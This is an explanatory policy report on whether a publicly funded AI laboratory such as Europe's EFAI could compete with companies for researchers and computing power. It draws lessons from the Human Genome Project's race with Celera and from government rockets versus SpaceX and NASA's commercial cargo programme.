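# Can publicly funded science megaprojects outcompete private rivals for talent and computing power?

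## The question and how to judge it

Publicly funded science megaprojects are research or engineering programmes so large that one or more governments pay for them, and a public body directs the work. Examples include the Apollo Moon landings, the sequencing of the human genome, and the particle accelerators at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Several proposals would organise advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, and some governments have begun to do so. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency.

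The question is whether one public body for advanced AI could hire the people and obtain the chips it needs while companies compete for them. CERN has seldom had this problem because no company builds particle colliders to sell their output, but a public AI laboratory would have it from the first day. Past contests between public projects and companies offer some evidence of how such a laboratory might fare, but they are easy to misread without knowing what each side was trying to do and what would count as winning.

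### What a frontier model takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, inside a program that turns text, images or sound into an answer, a piece of software or a series of actions on a computer. Training sets the parameters. The program makes a prediction about a piece of data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats across trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. Because the frontier is relative, a public laboratory that spent two years reproducing the best model of 2026 would have a good model in 2028 but would still be behind, unless the companies had made no progress.

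Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that scientific review on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. If one AI chip completes 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a round figure for recent hardware, it would need about 6,300 years to finish a run of that size. Twenty thousand chips would need about four months, but only if they work as one machine and constantly exchange results, so developers pack them into clusters with very fast connections.

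The usual unit for this is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. On the same assumption, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million GPU-hours. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, gives EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, enough for slightly under two such runs a year if no GPU-hours went to experiments. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimated that a public body would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two GPUs, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

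Owning a cluster costs far more than using one for a single run, because a run occupies the machines for a few months while the owner pays for their whole working life. A company fills the remaining time with its next model and with paying customers. A public laboratory without customers would have to fill it with research, share the machines or rent instead of buying. The cost of developing a frontier model is also growing 3.5 times a year, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis of an earlier plan for the European laboratory. If that pace holds, a fixed annual budget that pays for a whole model in its first year pays for 29% of one in the second and 8% in the third. Public budgets that legislatures set for five or seven years at a time are poorly suited to costs that rise this fast.

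The pool of experienced researchers is small because much of what they know comes from practice, and few organisations have trained models at the largest scale. In a run across thousands of chips, parts fail every day and the training can become unstable. The team has to choose the data, the model's design and hundreds of settings in advance, using small experiments whose results may not hold at full size, and a wrong choice can waste months of machine time. The organisations that have done this also keep much of what they know to themselves. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, counts proprietary data, model design and engineering insights among the things that commercial laboratories will not want to share.

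Talent and computing power also depend on each other. Chatham House warns that a public institute without access to the most capable systems may be a less attractive place to work, and concludes that it would need incentives able to compete with industry's. A laboratory short of chips will struggle to hire, and it needs experienced staff to use its chips well, so funding only one of the two may achieve very little.

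### Four roles for a government

One way for a government to get a frontier model, a sequenced genome or a rocket is to do the work itself, with its own staff and equipment. This gives it the most control over the direction of the work and the result, but it must hire under public pay rules and cover every cost overrun.

A government can instead join a consortium, in which several governments share the cost and the decisions. CERN is the standard example. According to an article in Science Business, it stands out for its international treaty, purely public funding, budgets that outlast governments, and a single physical site where people and equipment come together. Each member state sends one political and one scientific delegate to the council and has a single vote. The consortium raises more money than any member would spend alone. But its members have to agree on where to build, whom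 to appoint and when to change course, and they have little time to do so in a field where costs multiply every year.

Funding others is a lighter role, in which the government picks a goal, gives money or machine time to a company or university, and leaves the daily decisions to the recipient. For example, in February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest that will fund one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Finally, the government can take no part in the development and buy the result, as it buys aircraft or vaccines.

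A government that does the work itself or joins a consortium must compete for staff and chips. If it instead funds the work or buys it from others, its suppliers must compete for them, and those suppliers may be the companies that a public laboratory would have competed against.

Real projects mix these roles, so the line between public and private needs a rule. This report counts a project as public if governments or charities mainly pay for it and a public body, or a consortium of public bodies, directs it. A private rival is a company pursuing the same technical goal mainly with its own or its investors' money. EFAI is a borderline case. It combines public computing time with €800 million of private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), so whether governments mainly pay for it depends on how the computing time is valued.

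### Who pays when the work goes wrong

Three types of funding and purchasing contract come up repeatedly. A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. A milestone contract pays fixed sums when the supplier shows agreed results. In an advance purchase, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that regulators haven't yet approved.

Suppose an agency orders a new machine that both sides expect to cost €100 million to develop. Under the cost-plus contract, the agency repays whatever the supplier spends and adds a fixed fee of €10 million. Under the milestone contract, it pays €20 million for a finished design, €30 million for a working prototype and €60 million for the machine. Under the advance purchase, it pays the full €110 million on delivery. The table gives the agency's payment in millions of euros, with the supplier's profit or loss in brackets.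 It assumes the cost-plus supplier keeps its fee even if the project fails.

| What happens | Cost-plus | Milestone | Advance purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine works and costs 80 | 90 (+10) | 110 (+30) | 110 (+30) |
| The machine works and costs 150 | 160 (+10) | 110 (−40) | 110 (−40) |
| The supplier spends 90, shows a prototype and gives up | 100 (+10) | 50 (−40) | 0 (−90) |

The cost-plus supplier earns €10 million whatever happens, so it has little reason to save money. If the fee were a percentage of the costs, the supplier would have a reason to waste money, and United States law forbids federal agencies to sign such contracts. But a cost-plus supplier will accept work that nobody knows how to price, which includes much early research. The milestone supplier keeps what it saves and covers what it overspends. A firm will usually take that risk only if it has other funding or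 expects other customers afterwards. Under a pure advance purchase, the supplier must finance the whole development itself. In practice, governments often add money up front, which makes the deal more like a milestone contract.

Fixed payments also need a result that both sides can check. This is fairly simple for a rocket, which must carry a given load to a given orbit. It is harder for a frontier model, because a test that only the best model can pass when the contract is signed may be routine by delivery.

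### What counts as a lead

A lead means being ahead on a stated measure at a stated date. The most familiar measure is who reached the goal first. This works only if both sides had the same goal and agreed on what counted as reaching it, and rivals under pressure tend to announce whichever definition of success suits them.

Quality and cost are separate from speed. A later result may be more accurate, more reliable or much cheaper to use. For a service that people use for decades, these advantages can matter more than the date of the first demonstration.

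Control of the scarce inputs, which in AI are compute and researchers, often shows who is likely to win before there are results to compare. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies, says the US controls about 75% of the world's AI compute and that talent, data and ownership of models are also concentrated. A project with a larger budget than its rivals can still control less compute if suppliers have already promised the chips to others.

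The last measure is the terms of access, meaning who may use the result, at what price and under what restrictions. Much of the European interest in a public laboratory comes from concern about access. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a Paris conference in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and called for investment where dependency is riskiest. Someone with that worry might accept a model somewhat behind the best if no foreign government could switch it off.

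A project can lose on one of these measures and win on another. Suppose a company completes a scientific database in March and sells subscriptions to it. In September, a public project completes its own version, with fewer errors, and puts it online for free. The company wins on speed but loses on quality and openness. An investor would say that the company won, while a university laboratory with no money for subscriptions would disagree, and both would be right by the measures they care about.

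Spillovers also make it harder to judge which side is ahead. A spillover is a benefit that one project's data, methods or trained people give to another that did not pay for them. The World Wide Web began at CERN, and companies that never contributed to CERN's budget made fortunes from it. Public laboratories benefit from private research too. They freely use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If a company gets ahead with the help of public data, its lead does not show what it could have done alone. A public project that publishes everything as it goes also speeds up its rivals, so it may fall behind them even if it achieves what its funders wanted.

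### Why these cases, and how far they reach

Public projects and private companies have pursued much the same goal at the same time in five fields, namely genome sequencing, space launch, fusion energy, Covid-19 vaccines and weather forecasting. The differences between these fields make them useful to compare. The race to sequence the genome has ended, while the one for fusion power is still running. Governments mostly bought or funded the work in some fields and did it themselves in others.

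The comparison also includes CERN and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because advocates of a public AI laboratory often cite them. Neither had a private rival, so neither can show that a public project outcompetes one, but both show what governments can achieve without private competition. That is relevant because some proposals for a public AI laboratory would eliminate private competition by merging the companies. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a merger of all the companies from a new laboratory that tries to catch up with them, and considers only the new laboratory politically realistic.

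Seven famous cases cannot establish a general rate of success. If each contest between a public project and a company were a coin toss, five contests would still split 4–1 or 5–0 in favour of one side or the other 37.5% of the time. Fame also distorts the sample, because projects that fade away early leave few histories. Choosing different cases could also change the tally. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), an advocacy piece, cites Airbus, which European governments backed to challenge Boeing and which the piece describes as now the largest aerospace manufacturer in the world. A sceptic could cite Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together and that only their national airlines bought.

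The causes of a project's outcome are also hard to separate. A project with a generous budget often has an urgent deadline, a strong leader and a clear technical goal as well, and there are too few cases to isolate the effect of each statistically. We also can't rerun the genome race without the company to see how fast the public side would have moved. A single well-documented case can still refute a claim that something never happens and show the steps that led to it. Whether those steps would work again depends on how similar the conditions are.

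The Manhattan Project and Apollo are a poor match for a public AI laboratory in one respect, because they spent sums that no company of their day could approach. Private commitments to AI computing now exceed the inflation-adjusted cost of either programme, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), so a public laboratory would probably start with less money than its private rivals.

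## The Human Genome Project against Celera

Governments and a British medical charity paid for the Human Genome Project (HGP), an international programme to read the whole of human DNA. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In 1998 an American company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years. Both sides wanted the same sequence and used the same machines, so this is the most direct of the five contests. But they disagreed about the method and who should be able to use the result.

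A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion of these letters. In the 1990s no machine could read more than several hundred letters at a stretch, so both sides had to break the DNA into small pieces, read them, and work out how they fitted together.

### Two ways to assemble a genome

Both used shotgun sequencing, which Frederick Sanger and others developed around 1980. A laboratory takes many copies of the same DNA and breaks them at random, so that pieces from different copies overlap. A machine reads the pieces, and a computer program joins the ones whose ends match. In this toy example the program has three reads and accepts any overlap of at least three letters:

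```
GATTCCA
    CCAGTAC
        TACGGA
GATTCCAGTACGGA
```

The first read ends in CCA and the second begins with it, and the second read ends in TAC and the third begins with it. Nothing else matches, so the reads can only combine into the sequence on the bottom line.

Repeats break this method. The next two sequences both contain CATG three times, but the TT and AA between the copies have changed places:

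```
GGCATGTTCATGAACATGCC
GGCATGAACATGTTCATGCC
```

Cutting either sequence into every possible four-letter read gives the same 17 reads, so no program could work out which sequence they came from. A program may also merge the three copies of CATG into one and leave out the letters between them. Six-letter reads would solve the problem because they span CATG and include the letter on each side. Reading both ends of a longer piece of known length would also work. If an eight-letter piece starts with GGCA and ends with TGTT, only the first sequence fits. The machines of the 1990s read about 550 letters at a time, and many repeats in the human genome are longer.

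The HGP dealt with repeats by making a map first. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), who each ran one of the public laboratories, describe the steps in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. The project cut the genome into pieces of about 170,000 letters and grew copies of each piece in bacteria. It located the pieces using known landmarks in the DNA, chose an overlapping set, and then shotgunned them one at a time. This kept the program from mixing up repeats from distant parts of the genome, because they were in different pieces. They estimate that mapping and preparing the pieces accounted for at most a tenth of the sequencing cost.

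Celera skipped this preliminary stage and shotgunned the whole genome at once. It made pieces about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters long and read both ends of each. A program joined overlapping reads into continuous stretches, called contigs, and used the pairs of reads to arrange the contigs into longer chains with gaps, called scaffolds. Celera then had to place each scaffold on a chromosome, which it could not do if the scaffold matched no known landmark. Assembling the whole genome at once also meant that a wrong join could link DNA from distant parts of it.

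With either method, a laboratory has to read the genome several times. Coverage is the average number of times it reads each letter. If the reads fall at random, a coverage of *c* leaves about e^(−*c*) of the letters unread, or 13.5% at 2-fold coverage and 0.7% at 5-fold. In practice, more letters go unread because some stretches of DNA are hard to copy or read.

### The people the public project lost, and one it kept

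In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project at about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), in *The Human Genome Project*, recall that many biologists considered the plan gargantuan. All three later helped run the project for its three main funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, led the work jointly with the Department of Energy. Most of the money went to outside laboratories, mainly at universities. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first director.

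Craig Venter also worked at NIH, but in a different institute, where Watson had no authority over him. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002), a history of how the project was run, describes a bitter quarrel between the two men. Venter had a quick way of finding fragments of genes, and NIH was applying for patents on them at a rate of 1,000 a month. Watson told Congress that this was "sheer lunacy". Watson resigned in April 1992 after falling out with the NIH director over patents and his own shareholdings. Venter wanted more freedom than he had at NIH, and he got it three months later, when he left after a venture capital company offered $70 million to set up a non-profit laboratory for him, The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR).

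The public side nearly lost two more leading scientists at about the same time. John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St Louis were jointly sequencing a roundworm when an investor, Frederick Bourke, tried to recruit them for a private human genome venture. Morgan (2011), in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, recounts that Watson warned Sulston's British funders, who turned to the Wellcome Trust, a very wealthy medical charity. Wellcome agreed to build a sequencing laboratory near Cambridge, later known as the Sanger Centre. Staff moved into a converted metallurgy building in March 1993 and numbered more than 80 by the end of the year. The public side kept Sulston by giving him a large, well-funded laboratory, which he ran until 2000.

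In 1994 TIGR asked NIH to help pay for shotgun sequencing a whole bacterial genome. NIH refused because it thought the method would not work well. Venter appealed to the HGP's new director, Francis Collins, but failed. TIGR went ahead with eight staff and 14 sequencing machines. In May 1995, after 13 months, it announced the first complete genome of a free-living organism, *Haemophilus influenzae*, which has 1.8 million DNA letters. Even Watson called it "a great moment in science".

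NIH's reviewers had clearly been wrong about the bacterium, but it was harder to say whether they were wrong about the human genome, which is about 1,700 times as long and far more repetitive. When James Weber, a geneticist in Wisconsin, argued for shotgun sequencing it at a meeting in 1996, most attendees criticised the idea and predicted a "Swiss cheese genome". Weber thought the large centres simply didn't want to overhaul their laboratories.

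### Daily release of data

The same meeting, which the Wellcome Trust held in Bermuda in February 1996, produced the rule that most shaped the later contest. The Bermuda Principles required HGP laboratories to put human sequence online, free for anyone to use, within 24 hours of assembling a stretch of 1,000 to 2,000 letters. The earlier HGP policy had allowed six months, and most biologists released their data only when they published a paper.

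Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the HGP's daily sharing rule to the roundworm researchers Sulston and Waterston, who had found that it helped laboratories check one another's work and coordinate. For the human genome, daily sharing was also expected to stop patents from hindering research. Some laboratories worried about releasing poor data or losing credit, and the rule conflicted with policies in Germany, Japan and France that encouraged patents or gave others early access. But NIH and Wellcome together paid for 90% of the HGP's human sequencing, so the other members had to accept the rule to stay in the project.

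Any competitor could use the HGP's data too. Collins later chafed at being in a race in which he gave his rival new data every day. The HGP could not use Celera's data in return. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* explains that doing so would have required a promise not to redistribute the data, which would have defeated the project's purpose.

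### Celera's challenge

Applied Biosystems, a leading maker of sequencing machines, completed a much faster model in January 1998. The company could sell it to the HGP's laboratories, but its president thought it could make more money by owning genome data and selling access to it. Applied Biosystems and its parent company, Perkin-Elmer, set up Celera and hired Venter to run it. In May he announced that Celera would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. Celera was to have 300 of the new machines at $300,000 each ($90 million in all) and one of the world's fastest supercomputers to assemble the reads.

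The HGP had by then spent $1 billion and sequenced about 4% of the human genome. At that rate the whole genome would have cost $25 billion, but the rate was a poor guide to the remaining cost because very little of the money had gone to human sequencing. The project had first paid for maps, work on simpler organisms and better technology, and Celera could use the published results of that work.

Venter promised to release data every three months and to patent only a limited number of genes. When HGP scientists objected that this was far from daily release, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to Kabata and Thaldar's *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (2023). The scientists feared that they would soon have to pay a subscription to study human genes. The *New York Times* suggested that Congress might question the need for the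 public project, which might have to settle for sequencing the mouse genome.

### How the public side caught up

The Wellcome Trust, a charity, was the first to add money. Within three days of the announcement, it said it would double its support for the Sanger Centre, to $330 million, and that the centre would sequence a third of the human genome. Its representatives said they would lead the public effort themselves if NIH pulled out. The Trust could act this quickly because, unlike NIH, it didn't depend on a legislature for its budget. NIH then added tens of millions of dollars.

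The public laboratories spent much of the money on the same machines that Celera was using, which they bought from Applied Biosystems. Perkin-Elmer's president, Tony White, later said that in announcing Celera "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business". Celera got its machines first, but its parent did not want to keep them from the HGP, a large customer.

Collins also changed the goal from a nearly perfect sequence by 2005 to a rough draft covering 90% of the genome by the end of 2001, with the gaps to be filled afterwards. A draft was good enough for many scientists hunting for disease genes, and publishing it would weaken any patent claims. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins moved the deadline to spring 2000. The project had sequenced less than 15% of the genome and would need to work about ten times faster within months. In its experience, attempts to raise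 output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed.

The new machines worked badly for the first few months. But by January 2000 the HGP's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 letters a second, day and night. At that speed, it took 35 days to read as many letters as there are in the genome, and about six months to reach 5-fold coverage.

The project had 16 main centres, which had competed for the same grants and which Collins coordinated only loosely. From 1998 he concentrated the money and the work on five of them: Washington University in St Louis, the Whitehead Institute near Boston, Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute and the Sanger Centre. These five would do 85% of the sequencing, and the other 11 the rest. Collins had a good idea of which laboratories performed best because NIH had been paying for trial projects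 since 1996.

The five directors agreed to interim deadlines, a conference call every Friday, and access to one another's results almost as they came in. Washington University's laboratory grew to 200 people and ran in shifts for 19 hours a day. Technicians took over much of the work from doctoral students, who had found it tedious. Some scientists disliked the change. Sydney Brenner, who had founded the field of roundworm genetics, compared the managed project to "Stalinist Russia". NIH and the Department of Energy couldn't give orders to a British charity's laboratory, so the arrangement depended on the directors' consent. According to Lambright, fear of having to buy the data from Celera helped secure that consent.

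Accounts differ on how much of this was due to Celera. Sulston and Waterston had been calling for faster sequencing since the mid-1990s, and would have accepted 99.9% accuracy instead of 99.99%, or 3 million errors in the whole genome instead of 300,000. Collins and colleagues mention these calls and the usefulness of a draft, and treat Celera as one influence among several. But Collins had been waiting for the results of the trial projects, and proposed the draft soon after Celera's announcement. Lambright concludes that Venter pushed Collins into the decision, and the timing supports this.

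In *Notes from a Revolution*, a retrospective in Issues in Science and Technology, David Galas, Charles DeLisi and Aristides Patrinos agree that having two parallel efforts brought the sequence out sooner. All three had run the Department of Energy's genome programme. However, *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* (Maher, 2002) reports that Philip Green, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, argued that competition encouraged shortcuts that could harm the final result.

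### Celera recruits from the public side

Venter wanted to prove his method on the fruit fly before turning to humans. The HGP had a fruit fly project under Gerald Rubin at Berkeley, and Celera brought him onto its team with what he called "an offer I could not refuse". Celera announced the fly sequence in the summer of 1999, after only four months' work. Many of Rubin's HGP colleagues were appalled. Celera published the fly genome jointly with the publicly funded fly project, so the public side kept at least some of what he had built.

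The Department of Energy also nearly changed sides. In 1999 it signalled that it might let Celera help with the department's three chromosomes. It dropped the idea after NIH objected, Wellcome took the matter to the British science minister, and Prime Minister Tony Blair became involved.

No source counts how many people moved. Issues in Science and Technology mentions "many scientists" long involved in the HGP who joined or advised Celera. Yet Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute all stayed, and the sequencing depended far more on them than on Rubin. Collins had taken a pay cut to become director because, he said, there would only ever be one human genome project.

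### An agreed finish

The two sides discussed merging their data in December 1999. Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to distribute the result for up to five years, but Collins would accept no more than one, and the talks failed. In March 2000 Blair and the US president, Bill Clinton, publicly praised the HGP's policy of rapid release, and biotechnology shares fell sharply. Clinton told his science adviser to make the rivals work together. Patrinos then negotiated a truce, and on 26 June 2000 both sides announced their drafts at the White House. They published separately in February 2001.

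The two sides therefore made a political agreement to tie at a finish line they both knew was artificial. Celera's cost advantage was much smaller than its first announcement suggested. Lambright reports that the HGP spent about as much on its draft as Celera spent between 1998 and 2001. Newspapers compared $3 billion with $300 million, but those sums had paid for different things.

The public project produced a more complete sequence than Celera. It kept working on the gaps and declared the sequence finished in April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original schedule. By then it had sequenced about 98% of the gene-containing part of the genome to 99.99% accuracy.

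### Did Celera need the public data?

Every assembly in Celera's 2001 paper combined the company's own data, which gave 5.1-fold coverage of the genome, with HGP sequence that it could download for free. Celera cut the public contigs into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by half.

Waterston and colleagues argued that this built the answer into the data. Real reads fall at random and leave gaps, but evenly spaced ones leave none, so a program can easily put the original contigs back together. They tested this on chromosome 22, which the HGP had already finished. Within weeks, Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, repeating the test under conditions they considered more realistic. The table shows a contig length for each test. Half of the assembled sequence lay in contigs at least that long.

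| Test by | Reads given to the program | Contig length (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random, 2-fold | under 2,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, random, 5-fold | 11,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced, 2-fold | 421,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | The same, requiring exact matches | 2,488,500 |
| Myers and colleagues | The same, allowing 94% matches | 256,000 |
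| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22 among all the public data | 20,400 |
| Myers and colleagues | All the public data | 6,800 |

Most of the hidden order disappeared because the program had to allow imperfect matches to handle errors in the public draft, and because the rest of the genome supplied many more copies of each repeat. Part of the drop occurred simply because most of the public contigs were only 6,000 to 8,000 letters long to begin with. Myers and colleagues also pointed out that the public data went in as 677,708 unordered pieces, which Celera's 27 million paired reads had put in order. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million letters, compared with 0.27 million for the HGP's.

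This is a good answer to the charge that Celera merely reassembled the public genome, but a weaker answer to the charge that it relied on the HGP's map. Celera reported two assemblies in its paper and based all its biological findings on the one that used the map to help sort the reads.

A year earlier, a biologist at Brandeis University had taken Celera's side in the journal *Genome Biology*. *The slide rule and the calculator* (2001) argued that Celera had already assembled other large genomes without help, and had used the public data only because it would have been stupid not to. It recommended that governments stop competing and pay companies like Celera to sequence further genomes, provided the companies released the data immediately.

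Istrail, Sutton and colleagues published better evidence in 2004. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 from its own reads, plus 104,000 pairs of public reads to help with long distances. It reconstructed 92.7% of the HGP's nearly complete 2003 sequence, and 97% of it was in the right order and orientation. But the method had trouble with long duplications. Evan Eichler, a geneticist who studied them, told The Scientist that it did very well on 95% of the gene-rich genome but "fails miserably" on large, nearly identical copies.

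So Venter was largely right about the method, and NIH had been too quick to dismiss it. But Celera made this assembly ten months after the race ended, with improved software. The draft it published in 2001 relied on public data, so it cannot show how fast Celera would have been without them.

### What restricted access cost

Celera claimed intellectual property in the genes it sequenced first. This protection lasted up to two years, until the HGP sequenced the same gene and released it. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared later research and products based on Celera's genes with those based on genes in the public domain, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced both research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

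Genes were not randomly divided between Celera and the public laboratories, so if the laboratories had sequenced the most interesting genes first, Celera's would have attracted less research anyway. The release dates help to deal with this problem because researchers can check whether work on a gene increases when the restrictions end, and the result held across a range of statistical models. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from Celera's effect on the HGP's speed. Without the company, scientists might have waited longer for all of the genes.

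The result also does not apply to every kind of intellectual property. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or investment. The results may differ because a patent makes the sequence public, while Celera controlled access to the data itself.

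### After the race

Celera planned to sell what the HGP was giving away. Its parent company changed direction, Venter resigned in early 2002, and Celera moved into drug development and then diagnostic tests. Quest Diagnostics, an American laboratory company, bought it in 2011. According to Morgan, Celera eventually deposited its human sequence in the public database. It also released its assembly program, which researchers were still using more than a decade after the race. Whole-genome shotgun became the usual way to sequence a new species.

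The Californian company Illumina, rather than Celera or the public centres, went on to lead in sequencing machines. Applied Biosystems dominated the market at the time of the race, with technology that NIH and the Department of Energy had helped to develop. In the mid-2000s, other companies introduced machines that read millions of short fragments at once. Illumina took the lead after buying Solexa, a Cambridge University spin-off, in 2007, and was still the largest supplier going into 2026.

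Closing the last gaps in the human genome required longer reads. Machines from Pacific Biosciences and Oxford Nanopore, two smaller companies, can read many thousands of letters at a time, enough to span most of the repeated sequences that had left gaps in both drafts. A largely publicly funded group of scientists used these machines to produce the first complete human sequence, published in 2022.

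## Government rockets against SpaceX

For the first half-century of spaceflight, governments paid for nearly all large rockets and decided what they would carry. SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, now launches far more often than any government. Unlike Celera, it had the backing of the US space agency, NASA, which paid for much of the early work on its first big rocket. So this case compares a public project with a company, and also two ways for one government to spend its money.

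### The years when governments led

The Apollo programme had no private rival, because there were no customers for trips to the Moon. NASA landed 12 astronauts there between July 1969 and December 1972, at a cost of about $25 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, but NASA controlled the design, supervised the work and reimbursed their costs. At its peak in 1966, the agency received over 4% of federal spending. After the race with the Soviet Union ended, Congress stopped paying for the Saturn V, which last flew in 1973.

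NASA then built the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft that it hoped would make flights cheap and routine. It sold room on the Shuttle to owners of commercial satellites and planned dozens of flights a year, but the busiest year, 1985, had only nine. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, and the government soon stopped using the Shuttle to launch commercial satellites. The Shuttle program ended in 2011 after 135 missions, and NASA had no replacement ready. For almost nine years its astronauts could reach orbit only in Russian capsules.

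Europe's Ariane rocket gained the most from the Shuttle's withdrawal. The European Space Agency (ESA), a consortium of governments, paid for Ariane's development, and the company Arianespace sold the flights. In the 1990s Ariane launched more than half of the world's commercial communications satellites, although American companies competed with their Atlas and Delta rockets. The government-funded rocket outsold its private rivals for about two decades.

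The table counts attempts to reach orbit in selected years.

| Year | Space Shuttle | Ariane | SpaceX's Falcon rockets | All Chinese rockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| 2014 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 2017 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 2020 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 39 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 134 | 68 |
| 2025 | 0 | 4 | 165 | about 90 |

Ariane flew as often in 2017 as in 2010. It lost its position because SpaceX was adding flights at a lower price, about $60 million for a flight of Falcon 9, its main rocket. In December 2015 SpaceX landed the rocket's first stage, or booster, after a launch to orbit, and in March 2017 it launched a used booster.

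ESA's members had agreed in December 2014 to build a cheaper rocket, Ariane 6, but without reusable parts. They expected it to fly in 2020, but it first flew in July 2024, a year after the last Ariane 5. That same year, the European Union had to launch four of its navigation satellites on Falcon 9s. ESA also gives each country's firms contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays in. This keeps governments in the consortium but spreads the work over many factories.

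Alain Charmeau, then head of the company that builds Ariane, defended Europe's rejection of reusable rockets in a 2018 interview with *Der Spiegel*. With ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, he said, his factory would build one rocket a year and then have nothing to do. SpaceX avoided this problem by creating its own demand. About two-thirds of its Falcon launches in 2024 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. The launch counts therefore overstate SpaceX's share of outside customers, but even excluding those launches, it flew more than 40 times that year, while Ariane flew once.

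### How NASA bought cargo flights

SpaceX's big opportunity came from the Shuttle's retirement. In January 2004, a year after a second Shuttle was lost with its crew, President George W. Bush told NASA to finish the International Space Station, retire the Shuttle and get cargo to the station by commercial means. In 2005 NASA's new head, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a programme to help companies develop such a service. Griffin had previously run In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund for the CIA. Many NASA engineers regarded COTS as a side bet, according to the agency's official history of the programme.

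NASA opened the competition in January 2006. It listed four services, such as bringing cargo back to Earth intact, without specifying a rocket. Companies could choose which services to offer and how to provide them. NASA used a Space Act Agreement, which let it put money into a company's project without applying the usual federal purchasing rules. The companies kept their designs and could sell flights to others. Each had to find much of the money itself, so NASA also hired a venture capitalist to help judge their finances.

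In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended their agreement in 2007 after paying the company about $32 million. In February 2008 NASA replaced it with Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets. Because NASA had more than one supplier, Kistler's failure didn't end the programme.

Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*, list every payment. SpaceX's original agreement had 22 milestones worth $278 million. SpaceX earned $23.1 million for a management plan, $10 million for each of three rounds of private fundraising, $22 million for firing several engines together, and only $5 million for each of three demonstration flights. The first 14 milestones, worth 84% of the money, came before the readiness review for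 the first flight. NASA therefore paid for steps towards a rocket, much as an investor would, and could stop if SpaceX missed a milestone.

The larger reward was the business that would follow. In 2008 SpaceX was almost out of money after its small first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times. The fourth attempt reached orbit in September, and just before Christmas NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo deliveries. NPR's *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust* (2026) quotes an interview in which Musk recalled telling the NASA caller, "I love you guys."

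SpaceX made its first demonstration flight in December 2010, more than two years behind the original plan. That month NASA added $118 million of test milestones for each company, raising the totals to $396 million for SpaceX and $288 million for Orbital. The House Science Committee (2011) complained the following May that NASA had spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo without a demonstration at the station. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station a year later, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013.

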